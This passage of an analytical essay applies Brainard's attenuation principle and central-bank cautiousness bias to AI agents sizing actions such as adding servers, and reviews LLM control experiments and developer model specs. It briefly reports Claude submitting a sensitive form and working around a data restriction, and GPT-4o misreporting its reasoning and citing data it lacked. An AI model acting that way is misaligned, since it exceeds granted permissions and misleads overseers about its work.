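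Experiments are also unnecessary when an agent can learn the same thing by observing. An agent has to add servers to learn how strong their effect is, but it can often learn how persistent an overload is by watching it. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) studies a controller that knows its multiplier but not the persistence of the gap. By the worst-case criterion, the controller should never create a gap just to see how it develops, because the gap may grow before the controller has learned anything.

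Long delays also make an experiment less useful. If the first hour's reading arrives only after the second decision, it can't improve that decision, and the best first action goes back from 4.2 servers to 4. Experiments are also less useful near the end of a task, when little time remains to use the knowledge. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) therefore uses a policy that stops probing shortly before the end. In its simulations, probing helps only in a middle range, between cases where the probes do more harm than their information does good and cases where an agent that never probes does about as well.

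Finally, the multiplier may change faster than the agent can learn it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the website's multiplier is redrawn after the first hour. Learning its current value then lowers the next hour's expected loss from 20 to 17.9, rather than to zero. The best first action is 4.02 servers, barely more than if the agent could learn nothing.

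## When other actors respond to the agent's caution

In the examples so far, the size of the gap has not depended on what anyone expected the agent to do. For central banks it usually does, because firms that expect higher inflation raise their own prices, which adds to the inflation the bank has to fight. Dupraz and colleagues (2023) showed that this can defeat attenuation, an effect they call the *cautiousness bias*. A public that foresees a weak response expects inflation to miss its target, and that expectation widens the gap. The bank ends up acting as strongly as it had tried to avoid doing, and inflation still misses the target.

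### How foreseen caution defeats itself

Their basic model has two equations:

output gap = v − dr

inflation = expected inflation + k × output gap

Here v is a shock to demand, and r is the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation), measured from its normal level. The strength of spending's response to that rate is d, and k is how strongly the output gap moves inflation. The public forms its expectation of inflation one period ahead. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

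inflation = expected inflation + kv − dkr

This is Brainard's problem with expected inflation added. The multiplier is dk, and the bank knows k but only the mean and variance of d. Dupraz and colleagues kept k certain to choose the case most favourable to attenuation. Uncertainty about k would affect both the shock and the multiplier, and that correlation can justify stronger action.

Suppose a shock would put inflation 10 points above target, and the multiplier again has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. (These are the website's numbers, far too large for a real economy.) If the public expects inflation to be on target, the bank raises the real rate by 4 points and leaves inflation 2 points too high on average. But if the public foresaw the shock and knows how the bank behaves, it expects inflation to be 2 points above target. That expectation widens the gap to 12 points, and the bank closes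 80% of it.

| Miss the public expects | Gap the bank faces | Rise in the real rate | Miss that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 2.4 | 12.4 | 4.96 | 2.48 |
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The public's expectation is correct only in the last row. The model assumes rational expectations, meaning that people make no systematic errors given what they know, so the economy moves directly to the outcome in that row. The bank raises the rate by 5 points, as it would have if it had ignored its uncertainty, and inflation is still 2.5 points too high. By the bank's estimate, the expected loss is 6.25 + 25 = 31.25. A bank known to ignore its uncertainty would have kept expectations on target and had an expected loss of 25.

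If the shock is unforeseen, however, the public has already formed its expectations when the shock arrives. The first row of the table then applies, and attenuation works as Brainard described, with a loss of 20. If the public foresaw half of the shock, the bank would raise the rate by 4.5 points and miss by 2.25.

### Commitment and its substitutes

The bank gets into this position because it acts under *discretion*, meaning that it decides afresh each time and takes the public's expectations as given. Under *commitment*, it chooses a rule in advance and sticks to it, so it can consider how the rule will shape expectations.

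After a foreseen shock, any miss the bank plans to allow adds to the gap. If it plans to leave 2 points, the gap grows from 10 to 12 and the rate still has to remove 10. The bank can't move its rate any less by tolerating some inflation, so the best plan is to tolerate none. Dupraz and colleagues prove that the best committed policy responds in full to foreseen shocks and attenuates only its response to unforeseen ones. The real interest rate is the same as under discretion in both cases, but commitment keeps inflation on target after foreseen shocks.

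A bank that can't commit in this way can use a cruder remedy and appoint someone who worries less about uncertainty. Kenneth Rogoff proposed a similar solution in 1985 to the *inflation bias*, in which a bank tempted to push output too high ends up with more inflation and no extra output. Dupraz and colleagues show that the banker should discount uncertainty to some degree unless every shock is unforeseen, and should discount it more when the public foresees a larger share of shocks. When foreseen and unforeseen shocks are equally important, their formula implies that the banker should close about 90% of a gap instead of 80%. The table gives the expected loss for a gap of 10.

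| Policy | Foreseen | Unforeseen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuates under discretion | 31.3 | 20 | 25.6 |
| Ignores its uncertainty | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Less cautious banker | 26.1 | 21.4 | 23.7 |
| Best commitment | 25 | 20 | 22.5 |

The best commitment works only if the bank can distinguish what the public foresaw from what it didn't, and the public believes that the bank will act on that distinction. *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications* (Garga, Herbst and colleagues, 2025), a background paper for the Federal Reserve's review of its strategy, describes a similar tension. A predictable strategy gives a central bank more influence over expectations, but the bank needs enough flexibility to respond to unusual events.

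### What the result depends on

The result depends on expectations affecting the outcome and on the bank taking those expectations as given. It also matters how strongly expectations affect the outcome. If only half of any expected miss fed into inflation, the attenuating bank would raise its rate by 4.44 points and have an expected loss of 24.7, slightly better than the 25 from ignoring its uncertainty. With these numbers, attenuation under discretion becomes the worse choice once about 53% of an expected miss feeds into inflation.

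The public must also anticipate the shock and understand the bank's rule. In a version of the model where only 25% of firms update their information each quarter, the bank can attenuate at first, but it has to move its real rate by the full amount as more firms notice that inflation is off target. In another version, where firms look ahead to future inflation, the bank attenuates less the longer the shock lasts. A bank that would otherwise close 80% of the gap still makes 80% of the full response to a shock that disappears at once, but it makes about 98% of the full response if 95% of the shock carries over each quarter.

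In *A Simple Model of Monetary Policy under Phillips-Curve Causal Disagreements* (2021), attenuation also depends on what the public believes. If the public has rational expectations, uncertainty about the effect of policy doesn't change what the central bank does. Attenuation can appear when the public and the bank disagree about what causes inflation.

Caution can also shift average inflation. Attenuation pulls policy towards the setting whose effects the bank knows best, which may not be the economy's normal interest rate. After a decade of very low rates, a bank may understand low rates best. If that familiar setting were 1 percentage point below normal, the public would expect the bank to favour it, and in the running example inflation would average half a point above target. The real rate would still average its normal level, so the bank would gain nothing from the extra inflation.

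Some evidence suggests that central banks behave this way and that people notice. *Cautious Monetary Policy* (Ferrara, 2025) found that the Federal Reserve responds less to inflation and economic activity when uncertainty is high, and that demand shocks then cause larger swings in inflation and unemployment. It also cites evidence that professional forecasters perceive this caution. But a weaker response would produce larger swings even if expectations didn't change, and the study measures general economic uncertainty, so it doesn't establish that the cautiousness bias is large. *A pitfall of cautiousness* (Banque de France, 2024) notes that the model is too stylised to estimate how much harm following Brainard does.

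The argument has nonetheless entered policy debates. In 2026 Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the Reserve Bank of India, cited Brainard to defend a gradual response to an energy shock. BasisPoint Insight's *Hasn’t Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?* (2026) replied by citing the cautiousness bias. Much of that dispute is about how long the shock will last, which is a separate question from how strongly interest rates work.

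Dupraz and colleagues still call Brainard's principle "a wise recommendation for policy-making in general" and keep it for unforeseen shocks. Their objection applies when other people can anticipate the caution and their response changes the outcome.

### Users who inflate their requests

Dupraz and colleagues write only about central banks, but we can infer that an AI agent could face the same problem. The closest match would be an agent running a website whose customers' software sends duplicate requests when it predicts slow service. If each point of expected overload added a point of load, an attenuating agent would add 5 servers and leave 2.5 points of overload. If it instead credibly promised to clear any overload the customers could foresee, it would add the same 5 servers and leave no overload.

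A more common case might be a user who learns to ask for too much. Suppose the user wants the load reduced by 10 points and knows from experience that the agent delivers 80% of what people request, so the user asks for 12.5. The agent calculates a certainty-equivalent action of 6.25 servers and adds 80% of that, or 5 servers. This undoes the attenuation and raises the expected loss from 20 to 25.

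Here the user's request has changed only what the agent believes about the gap. The true gap is still 10, so the load is on target on average. Whether the user is making a mistake depends on what the user wants. A user with quadratic loss who mistook the shortfall for a fault in the agent would be worse off after correcting it. But a user who minds an overloaded website much more than idle servers may have good reason to want 5, because the agent is minimizing the wrong loss.

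Users may also keep inflating their requests after the reason for doing so is gone. If the agent later learned its multiplier well enough to deliver 96% of what users request, it would respond to a request for 12.5 by adding 6 servers and overshoot by 2 points on average. The agent could try to correct for this by treating every request for 12.5 as a request for 10. But users could respond by asking for 15.6, and an honest user who asked for 10 would get only 3.2 servers.

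*Disclosure* would help if the agent explained its reasons. A user who is told only the 80% figure knows exactly how much to inflate the request. The agent could report that it is adding 4 servers, that it expects 2 points of overload to remain, and that a fifth server would risk a much larger overshoot. The user could then accept the plan or say that overload is worse than overshoot, and the agent could change its loss function instead of responding to a gap the user has exaggerated.

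*Commitment* would mean promising to add the full 5 servers for a request of 10. The user would then have no reason to exaggerate, and the agent would know the true gap. If the user was going to inflate the request anyway, the promise doesn't change the expected loss, since the agent adds 5 servers in both cases. If the user would have accepted 4, the promise raises the expected loss by 5, so it makes sense only where explanation has failed. For *coordination*, the user and the agent could simply agree on a target load, and the agent could read the gap from the monitor.

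### Several agents acting on one gap

Other actors can also cancel the benefit of attenuation without knowing about it. Suppose two agents monitor the same website, and each, unaware of the other, applies the attenuation formula correctly and adds 4 servers. If all the servers share one multiplier, the 8 servers lower the load by either 8 points or 24. The load ends up 2 points too high or 14 too low, and the expected loss is (4 + 196)/2 = 100, the same as if neither agent had acted.

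| Servers added | Loss, shared multiplier | Loss, independent multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, 5 each | 200 | 150 |
| Two agents, 4 each | 100 | 68 |
| Two agents, 2 each | 20 | 12 |

Repeated action may not correct the error. Suppose the multiplier is 3 and both agents keep applying the same rule to each new reading. After the first step the load is 14 points too low, so together they remove 11.2 servers, which leaves it 19.6 points too high. The swings keep growing, whereas the load would have settled on the target if one agent had acted alone.

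Experiments with language models have produced similar swings. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, used a game in which 2 to 17 players, who can't communicate, each choose a number and try to make the sum match a hidden target. They see only feedback on the sum. When the feedback gave the size of the error, groups of models changed their total by about 1.39 for each point of error, while human groups changed theirs by 0.77. A change of 1 would have corrected the error exactly. At these rates, an error of 10 became an error of about 4 in the opposite direction for the models and about 2 in the same direction for the humans.

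A change of 1 in any player's number moves the sum by exactly 1, so the players had no multiplier to be unsure of, but they had to allow for one another's choices. Some people did this by keeping the same number for a whole game (19% of players in the largest groups), but none of the models did. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, which were Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of DeepSeek-V3, so the figures may not hold today. But agents built on the same model and given the same inputs will tend to make similar choices, and Maini and colleagues sometimes saw identical guesses.

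In their experiment, training a smaller model to keep its previous guess took it from almost always switching to almost never switching. Groups did best in between, which makes sense because some agent has to close the gap. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) ran a version in which the agents didn't know how many others were playing. Each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Giving the agents different personas and telling them to think about what the others might do made their choices more complementary.

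For the website, disclosure is most useful before anyone acts, since by the time an agent learns about past actions, both may already have acted. If the first agent announces that it is adding 4 servers, the second should add none if the multiplier is shared and 0.8 if the multipliers are independent. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) let ten copies of a small model see varying amounts of one another's past choices. More information tended to help, or at least do no harm, when the agents' interests were aligned, including in a game like the one Maini and colleagues used. It tended to hurt when agents could leave the work to others or crowd into the same place. Two agents with the same target have aligned interests, but if each had to pay for its own servers, seeing the other act might lead both to hold back.

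The agents could commit to fixed shares. If each promises to add 2 servers, they reach the best total without exchanging messages, but if one fails, the other's 2 servers leave an expected loss of 40. The operator could instead coordinate them by letting only one agent at a time change the number of servers. That agent would add 4, for a loss of 20.

An agent that can't find out whether it is acting alone should treat this as further uncertainty about its multiplier. If there is a 50% chance that an identical agent is acting at the same moment, each server the first agent decides to add may come with a second one. The effective multiplier is then 1, 2, 3 or 6, with equal probability. The attenuation formula gives 2.4 servers, for an expected loss of 28, compared with 60 if the agent added 4.

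## Does the model fit what AI agents do?

The attenuation formula makes five assumptions about a task. The agent can vary the size of its action, and an action of size zero leaves things as they are. The agent knows the target. Each extra unit of action has about the same effect as the one before, and the harm from missing the target grows with the square of the miss. The table compares these assumptions with three kinds of task an agent might receive.

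| Assumption | Setting server capacity | Issuing refunds or trading | Deleting a database or sending an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action has a size | Yes, in whole servers | Yes | Usually not |
| Zero has a clear meaning | Yes, the current number of servers | Yes for a refund, less so for a trade | Yes, nothing deleted or sent |
| The agent knows the target | Yes, the operator sets it | Sometimes | Often not |
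| The effect is roughly linear | Yes, for small changes | Often not | No |
| Harm grows with the square of the miss | Roughly | Rarely | No, and it may be permanent |

No published work appears to apply Brainard's rule to agents built on language models. The closest research is on measuring such an agent's uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good measure should be higher on tasks the agent goes on to fail, and that an agent that is unsure early in a task should gather information before committing. This helps an agent decide when to act, but not how much to do. An agent could be confident of finishing its task and still not know whether each server takes off 1 point or 3.

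### Servers, refunds and trades

Server capacity fits the model best, though the effect of each server is only roughly constant. Suppose 34 identical servers share a website's work equally and run at 70% load. Adding one server lowers the load by 2 percentage points, but the fifth added server lowers it by only 1.6. Assuming a constant 2 points per server causes a modest error if the load is 10 points above its target, since closing that gap takes 5.7 servers instead of 5. The error is serious for a gap of 35 points, because the agent must halve the load. That requires doubling the number of servers by adding 34, but the constant effect suggests adding only 17.5. An agent with a large gap to close should therefore add some servers, measure the load again and recalculate.

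A refund has a size and a clear zero, but the right amount may not depend on its effect. If a shop overcharged a customer by $50, it owes them $50. An agent that refunded $40 because it was unsure how the customer would react would be underpaying.

A goodwill refund, which a shop pays to keep a customer, is closer to Brainard's problem. But such a refund often achieves nothing below some *threshold*. Suppose a customer will stay only if the refund reaches a certain amount, and the shop pays the refund whether or not the customer stays. If the agent knew the amount was $50, it would pay $50, provided the customer was worth more than that to the shop. If the amount were instead equally likely to be anything from $30 to $70, reducing the refund to $40 would persuade the customer to stay only a quarter of the time.

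The best refund now depends on what the customer is worth. If the customer is worth $200, the agent should pay $70, because each dollar above $30 raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth $5. If the customer is worth $60, the agent should pay nothing, because a $70 refund would cost more than the customer is worth and smaller refunds fail too often to pay for themselves. The same uncertainty therefore raises the first refund from $50 to $70 and cuts the second from $50 to zero.

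Some trades fit the model well. A company expecting a payment in a foreign currency may tell an agent to offset the risk that the currency falls. The target is no remaining risk, and the multiplier is how closely the contract the agent sells follows the currency. If the agent is unsure of the multiplier, it should sell somewhat less than the full amount. A trade made for profit has no target, because the company doesn't mind earning more than expected. A trader may still have good reason to make a risky trade smaller, but only because they dislike large losses, not because they want to avoid overshooting.

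### When half an action does not exist

Suppose the website's agent can move the site to a larger database. This would lower the load by 10 points on average, but in this system the true figure is either 5 or 15, with equal probability. The agent can't move half the site. It should go ahead if the expected loss after the move is lower than the loss from leaving the gap alone:

(g − b)² + s² < g²

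Here b and s are the mean and standard deviation of the effect of the whole action. Rearranging gives the smallest gap that justifies acting:

g > (b/2) × (1 + 1/t²)

An agent that knew the effect was 10 would move the site for any gap above 5 points. With t = 2, the gap has to be above 6.25. The second bracket is the inverse of the share in the attenuation formula, so the uncertainty that cuts an adjustable action to 80% raises the threshold for an all-or-nothing action by 25%. If the gap is 6, an agent should move the site if it is sure of the effect, but not if t = 2. Uncertainty about an action's strength can therefore justify doing nothing when the action has only one size, but never when the agent can choose the size freely.

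This calculation still assumes quadratic loss, which poorly describes the harm from an action like deleting the wrong database. For such actions, an agent can often use a staged rollout, run a reversible trial or ask a question instead of taking a smaller action.

A *staged rollout* gives an action a size by dividing up the people or machines it affects. Suppose an agent is about to email 10,000 customers, and the email has a 5% chance of containing a wrong price, which would cost the company $10 per recipient. Sending it to everyone has an expected cost of $5,000. Sending it to 100 people first reduces this to $50, as long as the mistake is found before the rest go out. Unlike an agent that attenuates, this one still sends all 10,000 emails if nothing goes wrong. Staging doesn't help if reaching one recipient is enough to cause the harm, as when an email contains a password.

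In a *reversible trial*, an agent finds out what an action does before making it permanent. Suppose an old database costs $100 a month to keep, and there is a 2% chance that some program still needs it, in which case losing it would cost $20,000. Deleting it now has an expected cost of $400, which is less than the $1,200 it would cost to keep it for another year. But the agent could block access to the database for a month and delete it if nobody complains. This costs a little over $100, assuming that anyone who needs the data notices within the month.

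OpenAI (2025) gives a similar example in an earlier version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. A user asks the model to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from newsletters. OpenAI wants the model to suggest archiving the emails instead, and to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. It also recommends backups and *dry runs*, in which the agent simulates the steps without carrying them out. A dry run can show that a command would delete 4,000 files when the agent expected 40, but not whether anyone needs the files.

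*Asking first* works when the person knows something the agent doesn't. The owner of a database may well know that the accounts department uses it every January, but is much less likely to know how many points a new server will take off the load, so asking about that may only cause a delay. OpenAI also warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. An agent should therefore save its questions for actions that are hard to undo.

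### When one kind of miss is worse

Few operators would weigh overload and spare capacity equally, as quadratic loss does, since an overloaded website loses customers and an idle server only costs rent. The table shows how the best number of servers changes when the penalty for overload is larger or smaller than the penalty for an equal miss in the other direction. The gap is 10 and the multiplier is 1 or 3, as before.

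| Penalty for overload, relative to an equal miss below target | Best number of servers |
|---|---|
| One-tenth | 3.4 |
| One-third | 3.6 |
| Equal | 4 |
| 3 times | 5 |
| 10 times | 6.8 |

If overload is three times as bad as overshooting, attenuation disappears. The strong case normally counts for more because each server shifts the load three times as far as in the weak case, and tripling the penalty for overload exactly offsets this. If overload is worse still, the agent should add more servers than it would if it knew the multiplier was 2. If overshooting is much worse than overload, the best number falls towards 3⅓, the most that can't overshoot even if the servers are strong.

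*Macroprudential policy under uncertainty* (Bahaj and Foulis, 2016), a Bank of England staff working paper, reached a similar conclusion about financial regulation. Macroprudential policy aims to keep the whole financial system stable, for example by making banks raise more of their funding from shareholders so that they can absorb larger losses. Its tools were new and largely untested, and many people took Brainard's result as a reason to use them cautiously. But a financial crisis may do far more damage than too much safety would.

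To represent this, Bahaj and Foulis replaced quadratic loss with a curve that rises exponentially when the system is less stable than the regulator wants, and almost in a straight line when it is much more stable. They showed that if the losses are lopsided enough and the tool is effective enough on average, the regulator should use the tool more when its strength is more uncertain. They compared this to buying insurance. To guard against the tool turning out weaker than expected, the regulator accepts rules that are too strict in calm times.

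Their condition that the tool be effective on average matters because, when an action could easily make things worse, a greater fear of overload is no reason to do more of it. Suppose each of the website's servers either lowers the load by 3 points or, because of the extra queries it sends to the database, raises it by 1. The average reduction is only 1 point, and the attenuation formula gives 2 servers. Treating overload as 3 times as bad, or 100 times, doesn't change that number, because 2 servers leave the load too high whether they lower it or raise it.

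Bahaj and Foulis also found that a regulator with lopsided losses should respond to uncertainty about the state of the financial system. This uncertainty is additive, so it would make no difference under quadratic loss. Suppose the website's multiplier is known to be 2, traffic may push the load 3 points up or down, and overload is three times as bad as spare capacity. The agent should add 5.75 servers instead of 5, aiming for a load 1.5 points below the target. Uncertain traffic can therefore justify adding a few more servers when overload is the greater danger, though adding fewer because of it is still a mistake.

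The need to avoid permanent harm can override the average result. Suppose more than 4 points of overload would corrupt the website's database for good. The attenuation formula gives 4 servers, but the agent needs 6 to be safe if the multiplier turns out to be 1. The risk of permanent harm can also set a maximum instead of a minimum. If the agent were lowering a patient's blood pressure with a drug, and a fall of more than 9 points could do lasting damage, it should give no more than 3 units at first, in case the drug is strong.

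The advice is less clear when acting in either direction could lead to disaster. Bahaj and Foulis give the example of a government in a severe recession, which might spend heavily to prevent mass unemployment or cut spending sharply to keep its lenders' trust. Preparing for the worst therefore calls for strong action in opposite directions. An agent in this position would do better to look for a reversible step than to calculate how strongly to act.

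### When doing nothing is not neutral

Bahaj and Foulis warn regulators about *inaction bias*, the temptation to wait because financial risks are hard to see while the cost of reducing them is immediate. Regulators' tools take time to work, so a regulator who waits may act too late. The operator of a website could easily give an agent the same bias, because the rent for an extra server appears on the next bill while nobody sees the outage it prevented.

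Attenuation also depends on which setting counts as zero. The current setting is usually the natural choice because the agent knows most about how the system behaves there. But if an agent has just installed a software update and errors begin to appear, the current version is the unfamiliar one. The cautious step is then to restore the previous version completely, although this is a larger change than leaving the update in place. Restoring 80% of the old version could be worse than restoring all of it or keeping the update.

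An agent that stops halfway through a task may also leave things worse than if it had never started. For example, it may have switched a website to a new database before copying all the customer records. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told models to default to inaction when two of the highest-level rules conflict. That instruction is easy to apply when a model is deciding whether to answer a question, but for a task already under way, the agent needs to know in advance which stopping points are safe. OpenAI recognized part of this problem, since it also told models to prepare for a crash or a stop request before taking steps they can't undo.

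### Uncertainty about wishes and permission

So far, the agent has been unsure only about what its actions do. Often it is also unsure what the user wants, and then finding out matters much more than the size of the action. Suppose a user asks the agent to make the website faster. The load is 70%, and the user might want it at 50%, or might be satisfied with 70% and want a different improvement. These are equally likely, so the gap between the current load and the one the user wants is either 20 points or zero, and averages 10.

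With a multiplier of 1 or 3, the best number of servers to add is still 4, and the expected loss is 120. An agent that ignored the uncertainty about the multiplier would add 5, and the expected loss would be 125. But if the agent asks what the user wants, it can add 8 servers for a user who wants 50% and none for one who doesn't, and the expected loss falls to 40. Asking reduces the expected loss by 80, sixteen times the reduction of 5 from attenuation.

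Many misunderstandings don't involve a quantity. In OpenAI's example, a user asks a model to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. Deleting 80% of them would not have been a reasonable compromise between tidying and deleting.

Lack of permission is another separate problem, because an agent can know exactly what an action will do and what the user wants and still not be allowed to take it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around a restriction on data. Taking a smaller action would not have fixed either problem.

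### Other ways to restrain an agent

AI researchers have proposed several methods for making agents less extreme, some of which can produce the same action as Brainard's rule for a different reason. As with gradualism, we can distinguish these methods from Brainard's rule by seeing what happens when the agent learns the exact strength of its actions.

Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilization* in 2016 to protect against a faulty measure of success. The agent starts with a collection of ordinary actions, such as those human operators have taken. It scores each one, then picks at random from the best few instead of searching for the highest possible score. Suppose operators with a 10-point gap have added every number of servers from 1 to 10 equally often, and the agent picks from the top 30%. With a multiplier of 1 or 3, it adds 3, 4 or 5 servers. Its expected loss is 23.3, slightly worse than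 the 20 from always adding 4.

In return, the agent is safer if the score is wrong. If a programming error gave enormous credit for adding 1,000 servers, an agent seeking the highest score would add them, but the quantilizing agent wouldn't, because no operator ever has. More generally, its expected harm of any kind is at most 3⅓ times that of an operator's ordinary choice. But the 30% is fixed. If the agent learned that the multiplier was exactly 2, the scores would change and it would pick from 4, 5 and 6 servers, but still at random from the top 30%.

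Alexander Turner and colleagues developed *attainable utility preservation* to limit an agent's side effects. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalizes any action that greatly changes its ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing. Deleting a database would normally carry a large penalty because many goals could require the data, even if the agent knew exactly what the deletion would destroy. The penalty also discourages the agent from gaining much more power than its task requires. Unlike Brainard's rule, the method covers actions with no adjustable size, but its comparison with doing nothing raises the same question about what counts as zero.

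A simpler penalty on the size of an action shows how similar the results can look. Suppose an agent knows its multiplier is exactly 2 but pays a penalty equal to the square of the number of servers it adds. It minimizes

(10 − 2a)² + a²

and the answer is 4 servers, the same as for an agent whose multiplier has a standard deviation of 1. An operator who saw only this one decision couldn't tell the two apart. Only the attenuating agent would go up to 5 servers on learning its multiplier exactly.

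*Pessimistic reinforcement learning* comes closest to Brainard's rule because its restraint depends on uncertainty. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions work well from the rewards they bring. A pessimistic agent judges each action by a low estimate of its reward, and the estimate is lower when the agent has less evidence. This helps an agent that must learn from old records and can't try out actions itself.

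However, the action whose effects are best known isn't necessarily a small one. Suppose the website's records show that adding 6 servers leads to an average loss of 40, give or take 2. Operators have rarely added 4 servers, and the estimated loss from doing so is 20, give or take 30. A pessimistic agent compares the worst-case losses, 42 and 50, and adds 6 servers. Pessimism about the multiplier doesn't necessarily reduce the action either. If the agent prepares for the worst multiplier between 1 and 3, it adds the full 5 servers, as in Barlevy's version of Brainard's problem.

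### What developers ask of their models

In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to keep each action "proportionate" to its objective, minimize side effects and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. It also wanted the model and the user to agree on limits before a long task, such as a maximum cost and a time when the model must stop.

None of this is attenuation. Adding 5 servers to close a gap of 10 is proportionate whether the multiplier is known to be 2 or could be 1 or 3. A spending limit stays the same however well the agent knows its tools. OpenAI did link caution to uncertainty when it told models to minimize irreversible costs if a user's goals or values are unclear, but that uncertainty is about what the user wants, not how strongly an action works.

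OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists the five values as faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. An agent could try to derive attenuation from care or from minimizing harm, but neither value determines how much it should scale down its actions.

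Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the new one probably doesn't call for scaled action either. Users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. Mowshowitz regretted that change. OpenAI also requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in what looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise.

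Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements govern whether a model may continue, but they don't specify how many servers it should add when it has permission to add them and a poor idea of what each one does.

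## How well present agents know the strength of their actions

An agent needs the mean and standard deviation of its multiplier to apply the attenuation formula. The website example supplied both, but a deployed agent has to get them from its training, from records or from its own tests. Researchers have let language models run equipment directly, asked them to predict the effect of a change, and checked the ranges they put around their estimates. The models estimate the mean better than the spread.

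### Models that set a heater and a fan

In the experiments closest to the website example, a language model controlled the temperature in a simulated box about half a metre wide. Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) tested five models. The model could set a heater from zero to full power in steps of 5% and switch on a fan to cool the box. Every minute for six hours, it received the current temperature, the surrounding temperature and the target, and chose both settings.

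Qwen-3, a model with 14 billion parameters, missed the target by only 0.086 °C on average. GPT-4o and the smaller Mistral had average misses below 1 °C, though Mistral ran 15 to 20 minutes behind the target. The two smallest models, Gemma-3 and Phi-4 Mini, left the box several degrees too cold. (All five are far behind the best current models.)

The smallest models sometimes got the sign of the multiplier wrong. Gemma-3 turned the fan on to raise the temperature, and Phi-4 Mini turned the heater to full power when the box was 5 °C too warm. Even when models acted in the right direction, they differed in how strongly they acted. When the box was 5 °C too cold, Mistral set the heater to 10% of full power, Qwen-3 and GPT-4o to 80%, and Phi-4 Mini to 100%.

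A model can keep its average error low without an accurate estimate of the heater's strength, because it can correct itself every minute. If the website agent estimates its multiplier as 3 when it is really 2, but recalculates after each reading, it closes two-thirds of the gap each time. After five steps, only 0.04 points remain. An agent that can act only once can't make these corrections.

Østensen and colleagues also gave the two best models a physics simulator so they could try out a ten-minute plan before acting. In one case, GPT-4o tried a plan that would have ended 1.06 °C too warm, then one that would have ended 1.55 °C too cold, and then a third. Qwen-3 often overshot and undershot the target without the simulator, but kept the temperature steadier and used less heat with it. However, the simulator returned only a single predicted path for each plan, so the models could not learn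 from it how much the actual result might vary.

The models could also act less when told to. In some runs, the instructions prioritized minimal heater use over accuracy, and Qwen-3's average miss rose only to 0.098 °C. With the same instruction about the fan, it was 0.104 °C. Mistral almost stopped heating and missed by 6.5 °C. This restraint comes from a penalty on the size of the action, not from doubt about the heater's strength. The instructions also told the models to use smaller settings near the target, but an agent that ignores its uncertainty does that too, because the remaining temperature gap is smaller.

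Østensen and colleagues did not run a conventional controller for comparison. An earlier project at the same university did, in a real greenhouse of the same size with a live plant inside. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) reports that model predictive control had the lowest average error. This standard engineering method simulates possible plans and picks the one that scores best. The best version of GPT-4o behaved much like model predictive control but used the heater and fan more. The ranking is uncertain because the temperature sensor was accurate only to within 0.5 °C.

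*Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) compared several versions of the GPT-4o controller on this greenhouse. One had only its instructions, another could look up past runs, and others could consult a predictor. All of them followed the target. Looking up past runs or using one of the predictors gave the lowest errors, but some versions with a predictor kept oscillating near the target.

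In one example, the greenhouse is at 27 °C and the target is 30 °C. The predictor gives a final temperature of 30.08 °C for full heat and 28.93 °C for 80% heat. GPT-4o chose 80% because full heat might overshoot, and it wrongly reported that 80% came closest to 30 °C. It had no estimate of the predictor's error, so its choice only looks like attenuation, even though 80% is the share the formula gives when t is 2. Given the same task and a different predictor, it chose full heat.

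Those two predictors gave different estimates of the heater's strength, with full heat adding 3.3 °C over no heat in one and 1.4 °C in the other. The difference is evidence of how uncertain the heater's strength is, but each version of the controller used only one predictor. In another example, a database lookup failed and left GPT-4o with no records. It set the heater to 75% anyway and cited historical data as the reason.

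The heater's strength hardly changed during these experiments, but *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested agents in a grid game where moves sometimes failed and the chance of failure changed during play. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 3 models won between 22% and 50% of their games, depending on the model and the size of the grid. Some agents didn't adjust after a change. The game also had hidden rules, misread squares and spreading hazards, so these figures don't isolate the effect of unreliable moves. Every move is also the same size, so an agent that doubts a move will work can check its surroundings or take another route, but can't make a smaller move.

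Tests of controller design measure a different skill. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design*, gave six models the exact equations of 132 simulated systems and asked them to write control code. The GPT model succeeded 94.8% of the time and the Qwen model 50%. The models had no multiplier to estimate, because the equations stated how strongly each input worked and the code chose every action.

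### Predicting what a change will do

AI agents that do machine-learning research provide better evidence about the mean, because they often have to guess whether a change is worth testing. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to working programs, half meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. They then had five models predict the new score for each change and compared the predictions with the actual results.

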